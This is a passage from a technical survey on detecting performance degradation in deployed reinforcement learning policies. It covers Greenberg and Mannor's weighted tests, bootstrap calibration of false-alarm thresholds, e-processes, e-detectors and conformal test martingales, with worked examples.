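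1 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.3,

so it moves away from the alarm threshold. Over 25 episodes, with normal rewards, the probability of an alarm drops from 5% to about 0.1%, and further episodes reduce it still more. The plain mean has a 62% chance of detecting the same loss after a single episode.

To handle uneven losses, Greenberg and Mannor propose a partial degradation test, or PDT. Its alternative hypothesis is that a fraction p of the steps lose ε each and the rest do not change, without specifying which steps these are. An exact likelihood-ratio test would have to compare every possible subset. With 40 steps and p = 0.9, there are 91,390 of them. For small ε, dropping a term from the likelihood ratio reduces the search to a sort:

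1. Subtract the reference mean from each episode and multiply the result by Σ₀⁻¹, which gives one score per step.
2. Add the scores for each step over the episodes in the window.
3. Sum the lowest pT of these totals, rounding pT up, and raise an alarm if the sum is below the threshold.

If p were 1, this test would be the same as UDT. With a smaller p, it discards the steps with the highest scores, so gains at those steps cannot offset losses at others.

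Greenberg and Mannor prove that the power of PDT is within a term of order ε of the best possible, and call it near-optimal. The guarantee is weaker than that name suggests, because as ε shrinks, the power of any test with level α approaches α, and the gap between any two such tests is also of order ε. A test that raised an alarm at random with probability α, whatever the data, would satisfy the same bound. The reasons to prefer PDT are therefore its design and the experimental results.

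The two-step example also shows that discarding misleading steps does not restore the weight of the steps where the loss occurs. With p = 0.5, the test keeps only the lower of the two totals. The noisy step's rewards have been divided by 100, so in normal operation its total varies only a tenth as much as the quiet step's, and the quiet step determines the threshold. The loss of 20 in the noisy step lowers its total by only 0.2 per episode, so the test would need almost 70 episodes for an even chance of detecting a loss that the plain mean usually detects in one.

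### Hotelling's test and the mixed test

Harold Hotelling's test of 1931 is the standard method for detecting a shift in the mean of a multivariate normal vector whose covariance does not change. For K complete episodes with average x̄, and with the reference values treated as known, it computes

K (x̄ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀),

the squared distance of the average from its reference value, measured in units that allow for the variances and correlations. It uses the same matrix as UDT but looks for a shift in any direction. In the mixed case above, where UDT fails, Hotelling's test would detect the change with about 90% probability after three episodes, since no rise can cancel a fall in a squared distance.

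This generality makes Hotelling's test less powerful against a uniform fall in rewards. With 40 values per episode and normally distributed rewards, a fall that UDT detects 64% of the time would trigger Hotelling's test only about 12% of the time, because the statistic includes random variation in all 40 directions and the loss lies in only one. Like ADWIN, Hotelling's test reacts to improvements as well as losses.

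Since each test fails in different circumstances, Greenberg and Mannor combine them in a mixed degradation test (MDT). At every check, MDT computes each component's p-value and uses the smallest as its own statistic. The smallest of several p-values is low more often than any one of them, so the alarm threshold has to be stricter, which reduces each component's power somewhat. The paper's main text lists the components as the plain mean, Hotelling's test and PDT, but its implementation appendix lists only the plain mean and PDT. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the published code to see which version produced them.

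### Experiments on three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor tried the tests on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, in which a simulated person must walk without falling. They trained one policy for each task with A2C (advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), froze it and recorded its rewards in the unchanged environment. They then altered the environment without retraining the policy. The rewards went into the tests as averages over short intervals, and the tests ran after each interval:

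| Setting | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps per interval | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Checks per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Lookback windows (episodes) | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Episodes per run after the change | 30 | 50 | 30 |

The changes included a higher control cost, the part of the reward that penalises the use of force. In Pendulum, the researchers also added noise to the actions and altered the length and mass of the pole. They altered gravity and body mass in HalfCheetah and leg size in Humanoid. Each scenario had 100 runs, and each run began with episodes in the unchanged environment so that the windows held normal data when the change came.

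The experiments compared UDT, PDT with p = 0.9 and MDT with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test. All six tests used thresholds set by resampling whole reference episodes, and each raised a false alarm in close to 5% of runs on unchanged data. Differences in detection rate therefore reflect differences in power, not looser thresholds.

UDT, PDT and MDT detected the higher control cost in every run in all three tasks, usually within a few episodes, and did the same for noisy actions in Pendulum. The three competing tests had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. The plain mean failed in Pendulum even when the control cost reached 300% of its original value. For most other scenarios, the paper gives rates and delays only in charts. With 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too small to explain these differences. The average delays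 are harder to compare because they cover only the runs that ended in a detection, so a test that detects only the easiest cases can look fast.

The gain formula explains the failure in Pendulum, where the variance of the rewards differs widely between steps. If half of the 20 intervals had a variance of 1 and the other half 100,000, with no correlation, G² would be about 25,000, and no deployment would be long enough for the plain mean to perform as well. The control cost is also usually a small part of the reward, so even a threefold increase is hard to detect among the noisy steps.

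An operator may not want an alarm for a loss that the plain mean cannot detect in 30 episodes, because such a loss is small compared with the ordinary variation in return. UDT currently tests for any uniform fall, however, and will detect very small ones when G is large. Greenberg and Mannor suggest future research on a test that permits a small degradation.

In HalfCheetah, more data made some tests worse. In certain scenarios, the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test detected the change more often from the first 100 steps than from a whole episode, or even ten episodes. The noise in this task is greatest late in the episode, so the later steps added more variation than evidence of a change. Similarly, in the two-step example, the plain mean has 64% power with the quiet step alone but 11% with both steps. UDT and PDT gave the later steps little weight and did not lose power in this way.

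Both windows were useful in the same task. The five-episode window quickly detected a 30% rise in control cost, but a 10% rise was too small for it and required the 50-episode window. Running both in parallel avoids having to guess the size of the loss.

Unlike the CUSUM in the previous section, the one in these comparisons added up the rewards of successive intervals, each scaled by the standard deviation for its place in the episode, with k = 0.5. Neighbouring intervals are correlated, so the optimality results for CUSUM do not apply, and its poor performance is weak evidence about a CUSUM on independent episode scores. A stronger alternative, which none of the six tests uses, would accumulate s from one episode to the next. Page's test uses the log-likelihood ratio derived above, and when false alarms are rare, a CUSUM on s should detect a small uniform fall up to G² times sooner than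 a CUSUM on returns.

### Changes in the pole and in gravity

Lengthening Pendulum's pole produced the uneven changes that the weighted tests handle badly: some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. UDT failed, as in the two-step example. PDT did not solve the problem, because with p = 0.9 it can discard only two of Pendulum's 20 intervals, and the weights differed too much for that to help. PDT did better in HalfCheetah when gravity increased, because the weights vary less there and ignoring a few steps was enough.

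The shorter pole raised the mean reward but lowered rewards at some heavily weighted steps, and the weighted tests raised alarms. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as an advantage because it reveals slight changes in the environment before they grow and cause damage. For a monitor meant to detect a fall in return, however, these are false alarms, and the 5% limit does not cover them because it applies only when nothing has changed. An operator using UDT should therefore check the mean return after each alarm before concluding that the policy has degraded.

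MDT was the only test that worked in every scenario, including the changes to the pole's length and mass. It never performed much worse than the best of its components. Its detection rate on uniform losses was slightly lower than UDT's, but that seems acceptable in exchange for protection against the longer-pole failure, particularly as an operator seldom knows in advance which form a loss will take.

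### How many reference episodes the weights need

The theory assumes that μ₀ and Σ₀ are known, but in practice both are estimates, and inverting a poorly estimated matrix can magnify its errors. A full covariance matrix for HalfCheetah's 1,000 steps would have 500,500 distinct entries, and with 1,000 reference episodes or fewer, the estimated matrix would have no inverse. Averaging rewards over blocks of 25 steps reduces the matrix to 40 rows and 820 distinct entries, but then the test can run only once every 25 steps.

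Greenberg and Mannor repeated some of their single-decision tests in HalfCheetah with between 100 and 10,000 reference episodes. With 100, UDT gave its largest weights to the first steps of the episode, as it should, but some later weights were noisy. With 300, the distribution of the statistic in normal operation was stable enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably. The results with 3,000 episodes were almost indistinguishable from those with 10,000. In the two scenarios they examined, a 30% rise in control cost and a 10% reduction in gravity, the power was similar for every number of reference episodes.

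Three hundred crossings is a feasible test period for a warehouse robot, but that figure applies to one task with 40 values per episode. Tracking several signals, such as the reward and the temperature of each joint, would require many more crossings, because d signals multiply the number of entries in the matrix by about d². Greenberg and Mannor mention that this requirement can be reduced by assuming that distant steps are uncorrelated, but the long-lasting correlations in HalfCheetah would violate that assumption.

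### Later detectors

These 2021 experiments used one training algorithm and three simulated tasks, and the researchers introduced the changes abruptly. The results do not show how the tests perform on physical robots or during gradual wear.

Later work on detecting environment changes uses other signals. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes a Bayesian detector that tracks the agent's performance as it runs, and a substitute for the reward that relies only on states and actions. Such a substitute could help where no sensor can measure the true reward, since UDT would then have no rewards to weight. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025) uses a network that predicts several quantiles of the return instead of only its mean, and uses the spread between them to detect a change. That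 method requires access to the agent's network, whereas Greenberg and Mannor's tests require only the logged rewards.

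## Setting the alarm threshold by resampling whole episodes

The monitor in Greenberg and Mannor's HalfCheetah experiments runs 40 checks per episode over 50 episodes with two look-back windows, which makes 4,000 tests. At a 5% threshold, about 200 of them would reject on average even if nothing had changed, so a false alarm would be almost certain. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/4,000 = 0.0000125, or one in 80,000. Applying it requires estimating the value that the statistic falls below only once in 80,000 windows of normal operation, and a few thousand reference episodes contain too little information about such rare events. Randomly combining those episodes can produce any number of simulated windows, but the lowest values always come from the same few bad episodes.

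Ignoring the overlap between tests also considerably reduces power. A five-episode window holds at least 200 intervals of 25 steps, and only one of them is new at each check. Suppose the intervals were independent and normally distributed, and the monitor ran 2,000 tests using only this window. Bonferroni would set the alarm at 4.1 standard deviations below the mean. By a standard approximation for overlapping averages, 3.3 standard deviations would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, which corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.0005 per test. If a loss had an even chance of being detected at a given check with the 3.3 threshold, the window would have to be about 50% longer to give the same chance with the Bonferroni threshold.

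### Alpha-spending

Medical researchers face the same problem when they analyse a clinical trial several times before it ends. Alpha-spending methods divide the overall false-alarm probability among the analyses. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same p-value threshold for every analysis. For five analyses and an overall two-sided level of 5%, his threshold is 0.0158, compared with 0.01 under Bonferroni. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule starts at about 0.000005 and rises to about 0.04, which leaves most of the false-alarm probability for the final analysis, when the most data are available.

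Both calculations assume that the data are independent and normally distributed, and that the number of analyses is known. Rewards within an episode don't meet the requirements for the data, and a deployed policy may have no planned end. A rule that saves its false-alarm budget for later analyses is a poor choice when the joints may fail in the first week. Greenberg and Mannor therefore keep Pocock's constant threshold but find its value by simulation.

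### The procedure

Their method is called BFAR, for bootstrap for false-alarm rate control. A bootstrap estimates how a statistic varies by drawing repeatedly, with replacement, from recorded data. With the HalfCheetah settings, BFAR works as follows:

1. Draw 100 episodes at random, with replacement, from the 10,000 reference episodes and join them end to end. The first 50 fill the longer look-back window, and the other 50 represent the deployment.
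2. Run all 4,000 scheduled tests on the simulated deployment, without stopping at an alarm, and record their p-values.
3. Keep the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Use the 5% quantile of the smallest p-values as the threshold for every test.

During deployment, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any p-value falls below this threshold. About 5% of the simulated deployments would have raised an alarm, so a healthy deployment of 50 episodes should have about a 5% chance of raising one. The overlap between tests needs no separate correction, because all the tests in a simulation use the same sequence of episodes. P-values also put different windows and statistics on a common scale, so one threshold works for several tests run in parallel.

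A second bootstrap supplies the p-values. For a check after τ steps of the current episode, it draws enough whole reference episodes to fill the window, adds the first τ steps of another and computes the statistic. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulated values at or below the observed value) / (B + 1).

A check at step 300 compares the robot's current crossing with reference crossings that also stop at step 300, so a slow start from rest does not count as a fault. HalfCheetah has 40 check positions and two windows, so BFAR needs 80 comparison distributions, which it stores and reuses in every simulated deployment.

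The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the simulated deployments reach this minimum, the threshold equals it, and the monitor can never raise an alarm because no p-value can fall below the threshold. Greenberg and Mannor's algorithm checks for this case and returns an error. The user must then increase B, shorten the monitoring period or accept a higher false-alarm rate. A threshold of 0.0005, as in the simplified example above, requires a B of at least 2,000.

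Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence between rewards within each episode. Shuffling individual rewards, as in Song's simulation, would destroy it. The simulation keeps HalfCheetah's long correlations, changing variance and non-normal rewards without needing a model of them. The bootstrap breaks the sequence only at the resets between episodes, and the method assumes that episodes are independent of each other.

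### Measured false-alarm rates

Greenberg and Mannor measured the false-alarm rates of close to 5% over 100 runs per test, on episodes that BFAR had not used. The tests included CUSUM, whose running sum is very different from a window average, so the calibration does not depend on one form of statistic. Calibration took about 30 minutes per environment and statistic on a single processor core, and an operator needs to run it only once, before monitoring begins.

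A hundred runs can reveal a large error in the false-alarm rate but not a small one. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% will raise between one and nine false alarms in about 97% of such experiments, but a test with a true rate of 8% will also raise nine or fewer about 70% of the time. The results are good evidence that BFAR can handle complicated dependence within episodes. They don't show whether it can handle dependence between episodes, because the simulator started each episode from a random initial state, which made the episodes independent.

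### Correlated and seasonal episodes

Suppose 10% of the warehouse robot's crossings are on a wet floor, and these come in runs of 20 because the floor stays wet all afternoon. The reference data contain the right proportion of wet crossings, but BFAR scatters them at random. In its simulated deployments, a given five consecutive crossings have a one in 100,000 chance of all being wet, whereas in the warehouse five wet crossings in a row occur every wet afternoon. If five wet crossings are enough to pull the average below the threshold, the monitor will raise a false alarm on the first such afternoon.

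Milder dependence also causes more false alarms. In the earlier autoregressive example with φ = 0.5, the variance of a five-episode average is 2.2 times its value for independent episodes. A threshold set 3.3 standard deviations below the mean by assuming independence is therefore only 2.2 standard deviations below it. The probability of a false alarm at a single check rises from about 0.0005 to 0.014.

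The operator can reduce this error by drawing whole afternoons or days instead of single episodes, but this leaves far fewer units to draw from. Three hundred crossings over ten days provide only ten daily blocks. Seasonal effects are harder to handle because a summer record contains no winter crossings to resample. The reference period then has to cover a full seasonal cycle, or the operator needs a separate reference set for each season.

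### How many reference episodes calibration needs

The 300 reference episodes that were enough for single-decision tests in HalfCheetah may be too few for repeated testing, which depends on rarer values of the statistic. For the healthy robot that trips once in 200 crossings, a reference set of 300 crossings has a 22% chance of containing no trips. If it contains none, and one trip is enough to trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate over 50 crossings will be at least 22%, the chance of at least one trip in those 50. With 1,000 reference crossings, the chance of recording no trips falls below 1%.

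A small reference set causes another error because BFAR draws its simulated deployments from the same episodes it uses as the standard of comparison. The simulated averages vary around the mean of the reference set, whereas real ones vary around the true mean. With 100 reference episodes, the difference between a real 50-episode average and the reference mean has 1.5 times the variance that BFAR simulates. With 10,000 reference episodes, the ratio is 1.005.

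Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, describe a related bias in other detectors that draw their test windows from the reference set. To avoid it, they randomly split the reference data in each simulation, using one part for comparison and the rest as test data. The same split would suit BFAR when reference episodes are scarce, though it leaves fewer episodes for each purpose.

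### Long deployments

BFAR's guarantee covers only the number of episodes in the simulated deployment. If each block of 50 episodes has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 episodes is 64%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because windows carry data from one block into the next, so false alarms tend to cluster. Even so, a monitor calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate over 50 episodes is more likely than not to raise a false alarm over 1,000.

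To keep the rate at 5% over 1,000 independent episodes, the operator would have to allow only about 0.26% per block of 50. Alternatively, BFAR could simulate all 1,000 episodes. This requires 80,000 tests per simulated deployment, and if the time grows in proportion, the half-hour calibration becomes a ten-hour one. That cost is acceptable for a calculation done once, but the reference data impose a more serious limit. A mishap that occurs once in 20,000 episodes can by itself use up the 5% allowance over 1,000 episodes, yet a reference set of 10,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. More simulation cannot make up for the missing example. (Some tests avoid the need to choose a horizon by using a guarantee that holds however long they run.)

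Cobb and colleagues show that, with overlapping windows and a constant threshold, a false alarm is more likely at the first test after the window fills than at later ones. Later tests share most of their data with tests that have already passed, so they are less likely to raise an alarm. To correct this, the researchers simulate many healthy data streams and set a separate threshold for each step, so that a fixed fraction of the streams without an earlier alarm cross it. This makes the risk of a false alarm the same at every step. For a window of W observations, the thresholds settle to a constant after the first W tests. The method assumes a large reference set and independent observations, so for a policy the natural observation is a whole episode.

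*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) also uses thresholds that vary over a fixed monitoring period and extends them to correlated data. In its simulations, threshold functions with few separate levels work better, because errors in the early levels carry over into the later ones.

### Tasks without episodes

A pump controller or a data-centre cooling policy may run for months without a reset, so its record has no episodes to resample. A block bootstrap instead cuts the record into blocks of consecutive observations and joins randomly chosen blocks into new sequences. This preserves correlation within each block but not across the joins. The method assumes that the healthy process is stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on the date, and that correlation fades in much less time than a block spans. The record must also contain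 many blocks.

*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that uses a circular block bootstrap, in which a block that runs past the end of the record continues from the record's beginning. Users can set the threshold to target either a false-alarm probability or an average run length. Moen and colleagues note that River, a widely used library that includes ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, offers neither form of calibration.

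The package's default block length is about the cube root of the record length, which can be much too short for control data. For 10,000 observations it is 22, but rewards in HalfCheetah remain correlated for hundreds of steps. If the correlation between rewards shrinks by 1% with each step, resampling in blocks of 22 reproduces only about a tenth of the variance of a long average. An alarm set three estimated standard deviations below the mean would then be less than one true standard deviation below it. Users should therefore measure how long the correlation lasts before accepting the default.

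*SCAN* (2026) recalculates its threshold as the data arrive. To compare two neighbouring windows, it pools their observations and resamples them in blocks, with tapered ends to smooth the joins. This lets the threshold follow slow changes in the noise, even after an old reference set is out of date. But if the policy has just degraded, the pool mixes old and new rewards. The resampled windows then vary more, which raises the threshold and may hide the loss. *SCAN* also uses a Bonferroni correction, so 4,000 tests would again require at least 80,000 resamples per threshold to estimate the one-in-80,000 tail.

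*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* uses a dependent multiplier bootstrap, which multiplies deviations from the average by random numbers instead of cutting the record into blocks. The random numbers are correlated over time, so neighbouring deviations tend to keep or change sign together. The user must still choose how far that correlation extends, which is much like choosing a block length.

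All these methods can set the threshold too leniently if the reference record contains an unnoticed change, because a bootstrap will treat an old fall in reward as normal variation. *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) addresses this problem in tests on completed records. It estimates where the mean changed, subtracts separate means before and after that point, and excludes the observations close to it. It then applies random multipliers to sums over blocks of the remaining data, using the same multipliers for every signal to preserve the correlations between signals as well. An operator could use this approach to check a long reference record before calibrating a monitor on it. The correction removes the shift from the noise estimate, but the operator still has to decide whether the mean before or after the change represents a policy that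 works well.

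## Tests that stay valid however long they run

A threshold from BFAR covers only as many episodes as the calibration simulated. An operator who does not know how long the robot will stay in service can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The method is to keep a running measure of evidence, M, that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to grow while the null hypothesis is true:

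E[Mᵢ | record up to episode i − 1] ≤ Mᵢ₋₁.

A process with these properties is a test supermartingale, or a test martingale if the two sides are equal. An e-process is more general. It only has to be non-negative and have an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning a time chosen by a rule that uses only the data so far. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) point out in *E-detectors* that this generality matters because, for some null hypotheses, every test martingale is constant but a useful e-process still exists.

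Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such evidence misleads. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the monitor stops when M first reaches 1/α, or after n episodes if that comes sooner. When it stops, the expected value of M is at most 1. M is at least 1/α if it reached the threshold and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the threshold within n episodes. That probability is therefore at most α. Since this holds for every n, it holds for a deployment of any length.

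### A monitor for task success

Suppose the operator records only whether each crossing succeeds. The null hypothesis is that the next crossing succeeds with probability at least 0.8, whatever has happened before. The monitor multiplies M by 0.75 after a success and by 2 after a failure. At a success probability of exactly 0.8, the expected factor is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1,

and at any higher probability it is below 1. M is therefore a test supermartingale, and an alarm at M = 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

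If the success probability falls to 0.6 at the start of monitoring, log M grows on average by

0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.105

per episode. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes roughly 29 episodes. The two factors are the likelihood ratios for a success probability of 0.6 against 0.8, and 0.105 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two cases. The delay thus has the same form, log(threshold)/D, as in the classical theory.

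Each factor works like the payoff of a bet against the null hypothesis. Here it equals 1 + 1.25 × (F − 0.2), where F is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success, and 1.25 is the size of the bet. Any bet that keeps the factors non-negative preserves the false-alarm limit, but a poorly chosen one greatly reduces power. If success falls only to 0.7, log M grows by just 0.0066 per episode on average, and the alarm takes more than 450 episodes. With factors of 0.875 and 1.5, which suit a fall to 0.7, it would take about 106.

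An operator who does not know the size of the loss can run both versions and average their evidence, because an average of e-processes is an e-process. The average reaches 20 as soon as either version reaches 40, so the delay is at most about 35 episodes for the larger fall and 131 for the smaller one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, average over a continuous range of bets to detect players who depart from an equilibrium in a repeated game. For a mean loss of η in payoffs that differ by at most 1, they prove that the expected time to reach a threshold b is at most

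12 (log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)) / η².

With b = 20 and η = 0.2, this gives about 1,900 rounds. The formula shows how the delay grows as the loss shrinks, but it is too loose for planning a deployment.

### Evidence lost in a good period

The example assumed that the success rate fell at the start. Suppose instead that the robot first succeeds in 90% of its crossings for 100 episodes. Each episode then lowers log M by 0.19 on average, so by the end M is about six billionths. If the success rate then falls to 60%, M has to recover from this decline before it can approach the threshold, and the expected delay is about 210 episodes instead of 29. After 1,000 good episodes, it would be about 1,840. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the monitor detects the fall too slowly to be of much use.

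Shin and colleagues solve this problem with e-detectors, which start a new e-process at every episode, so that one of them always begins at the moment of the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts form adds up all these processes, and the CUSUM form takes the largest. If Lᵢ is the factor for episode i, neither form needs to store the separate processes:

- Shiryaev–Roberts: Mᵢ = Lᵢ (Mᵢ₋₁ + 1)
- CUSUM: Mᵢ = Lᵢ max(Mᵢ₋₁, 1)

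Both recursions start from M₀ = 0. If the factors are likelihood ratios, these are the classical recursions that Wang and Xie review. Shin and colleagues allow any factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

An e-detector with threshold A has an average run length of at least A because, as in the classical Shiryaev–Roberts test, its expected value grows by at most 1 per episode when nothing has changed. The observations don't need to be independent or identically distributed. With A = 1,000, the CUSUM form detects the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in about 66 episodes, however long the good period lasted. When both forms use the threshold A, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form. Its sum is never smaller than the largest term, which the CUSUM form uses, so it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM form.

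The same method works on returns with known limits. For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the null hypothesis is that the mean return given the past is at least 50. Under this hypothesis, the factor 1 + 0.02 × (50 − Rᵢ) is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1. If the mean falls to 40, log M grows by about 0.17 per episode and reaches ln 1,000 after about 41 episodes. The CUSUM chart with h = 5 needs only about ten episodes for a similar average run length, but its published run length assumes independent, normal returns.

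Shin and colleagues tried an e-detector on eight seasons of points margins for the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the mean was at most −1 before the change. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This is a single example, chosen with the outcome known, and it provides little evidence about typical delays.

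An e-detector will eventually raise a false alarm if a deployment never ends. Shin and colleagues limit the probability of ever raising one by giving the e-process that starts at episode j an initial weight, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With weights of 1/(j(j + 1)) and a threshold of 20, a fall to 0.6 after 1,000 good episodes takes about 161 episodes to detect, compared with 66 for the e-detector and 1,840 for a single e-process.

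### Confidence sequences and an estimated baseline

The limit of 0.8 in these examples was a fixed requirement. If the operator estimates it from reference data, the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the true success probability is 0.76. A reference set of 100 episodes will contain at least 80 successes about one time in five. A monitor that uses 0.8 as the limit then has an expected factor of 1.05 while the robot is healthy, and its maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

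Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build this error into the test. Their measure of performance is the risk, meaning the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1, such as the probability of failure. From the reference data they compute an upper bound U on the reference risk, which holds with probability 1 − δ_S. From the deployment data they compute a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk. The test raises an alarm when

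Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence: with probability 1 − δ_T, all of them hold at once, at every t. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, and Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each half of the total.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to run an e-process against every candidate value of the risk and discard each value when the evidence against it reaches 1/δ_T. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary 90% bound as data arrived, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

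The upper bound U can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, write out as the observed risk plus

√(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n₀)

for n₀ reference episodes. With δ_S = 0.025, the added term is 0.043 for 1,000 episodes and 0.136 for 100. A robot that failed in 10% of 1,000 reference crossings thus has U = 14.3%, and with a tolerance of five points the alarm comes only when Lₜ exceeds 19.3%. Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations they reduced the added term to about 0.025 for 1,000 observations.

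When the environment drifts, there is no single risk to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas track the running risk, the average of the expected losses since deployment began. Their test assumes that observations are independent but lets the distribution change at every step. In a simulation where the mix of cases shifted every 200 observations, it consistently detected the harmful increase. However, the running risk rises slowly when losses increase after a long period of good performance. If the robot above fails in 10% of its first 1,000 crossings and 40% of later ones, the running risk passes 19.3% only after about 450 more crossings, even with no uncertainty in Lₜ.

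Starting a new test at every observation avoids this, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that it gives an average run length of at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as abrupt changes, and its expected detection delay is shorter when risk increases more.

The tolerance ε lets the test ignore harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas took an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits and ran it on blurred, shifted or scribbled-over versions. They did 50 runs for each type of change, testing for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only the shifted digits were consistently harmful, although they looked the least altered to a human reader.

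Zhang, Cai and colleagues reduce the number of outcome labels the test needs by using a second model to predict the missing ones. Suppose a camera-based judge classifies 15% of 1,000 unlabelled crossings as failures. In another 50 crossings that people also checked, the judge counted eight failures and the people counted six. The corrected failure rate is 0.15 + (6 − 8)/50 = 11%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, provided the labelled crossings come from the same conditions as the rest. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, so the test can raise an alarm sooner.

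### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale needs no limit on the success rate or return. Its null hypothesis is exchangeability: the observations so far would have been equally likely in any other order. The test has three parts:

1. Give each observation a score that measures how strange it is. For a policy, this could be the negative of the return.
2. Compute the conformal p-value, the fraction of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. Ties count in a random proportion.
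3. Multiply the evidence by a factor that is large for small p-values and has mean 1 when the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1.

If the scores are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are uniform and independent. A common choice converts each p-value p into the factor ε p^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 5 when p = 0.01, 1 when p = 0.25 and 0.5 when p = 1. The product of these factors is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Averaging the product over several values of ε again avoids the need to choose one.

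The score and the factor determine which changes the test can detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise the approach because it may raise an alarm for any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not. Using the negative return with the factor above makes the test respond mainly to unusually low returns. However, the test still makes no allowance for a small loss. After an abrupt fall, the low returns also gradually enter the comparison set and begin to look normal.

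Serial correlation is a more serious problem. If one poor crossing makes another more likely, low p-values cluster, and the product can grow quickly during each cluster even though nothing has changed in the long term.

### Alarms on every real stream

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how badly this can go wrong in forecasting, rather than in reinforcement learning. Three frozen models forecast five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use, and an adaptive filter corrected the forecasts as outcomes arrived. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's errors, comparing each with the previous 250, and raised an alarm when the evidence reached 20. Each alarm reset the evidence and made the filter adapt faster.

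They ran three versions of the system on each combination of stream and model, with three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs on uncontaminated data. If Ville's inequality had applied, at most about seven runs would have raised an alarm on average, but all 135 did. The first alarm came between steps 6 and 4,274, with a median of 460, and each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

Some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the weather or traffic, since "uncontaminated" streams were not necessarily stable. The runs also share only five streams. Two control experiments help separate the possible causes. In the first, Han and Qu ran the same martingale code on exchangeable synthetic scores, and at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm in any condition, so the code was not at fault. In the second, they ran the whole system on synthetic data with independent noise and no drift, and all 60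 runs raised alarms, the first within 67 steps. The adapting filter evidently made its own errors non-exchangeable, although the experiment does not show which part of the system was responsible.

A frozen policy has no adapting filter, so that cause would be absent, but dependence between overlapping observations could remain. Each step in the study revealed the outcomes for a 96-step forecast, and successive forecasts shared 95 of those steps. A monitor that scores a policy by averaging its rewards over overlapping windows creates the same kind of dependence, as the moving average did in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's trial.

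E-detectors did not solve the problem. Han and Qu replayed the recorded p-values through both the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts forms, with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Every run raised an alarm at every threshold. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts form raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with an expected average of between 1.3 and 5.2 for exchangeable data. Restarting the evidence removes the effect of a long good period, but each restarted process still falsely assumes that the data are exchangeable.

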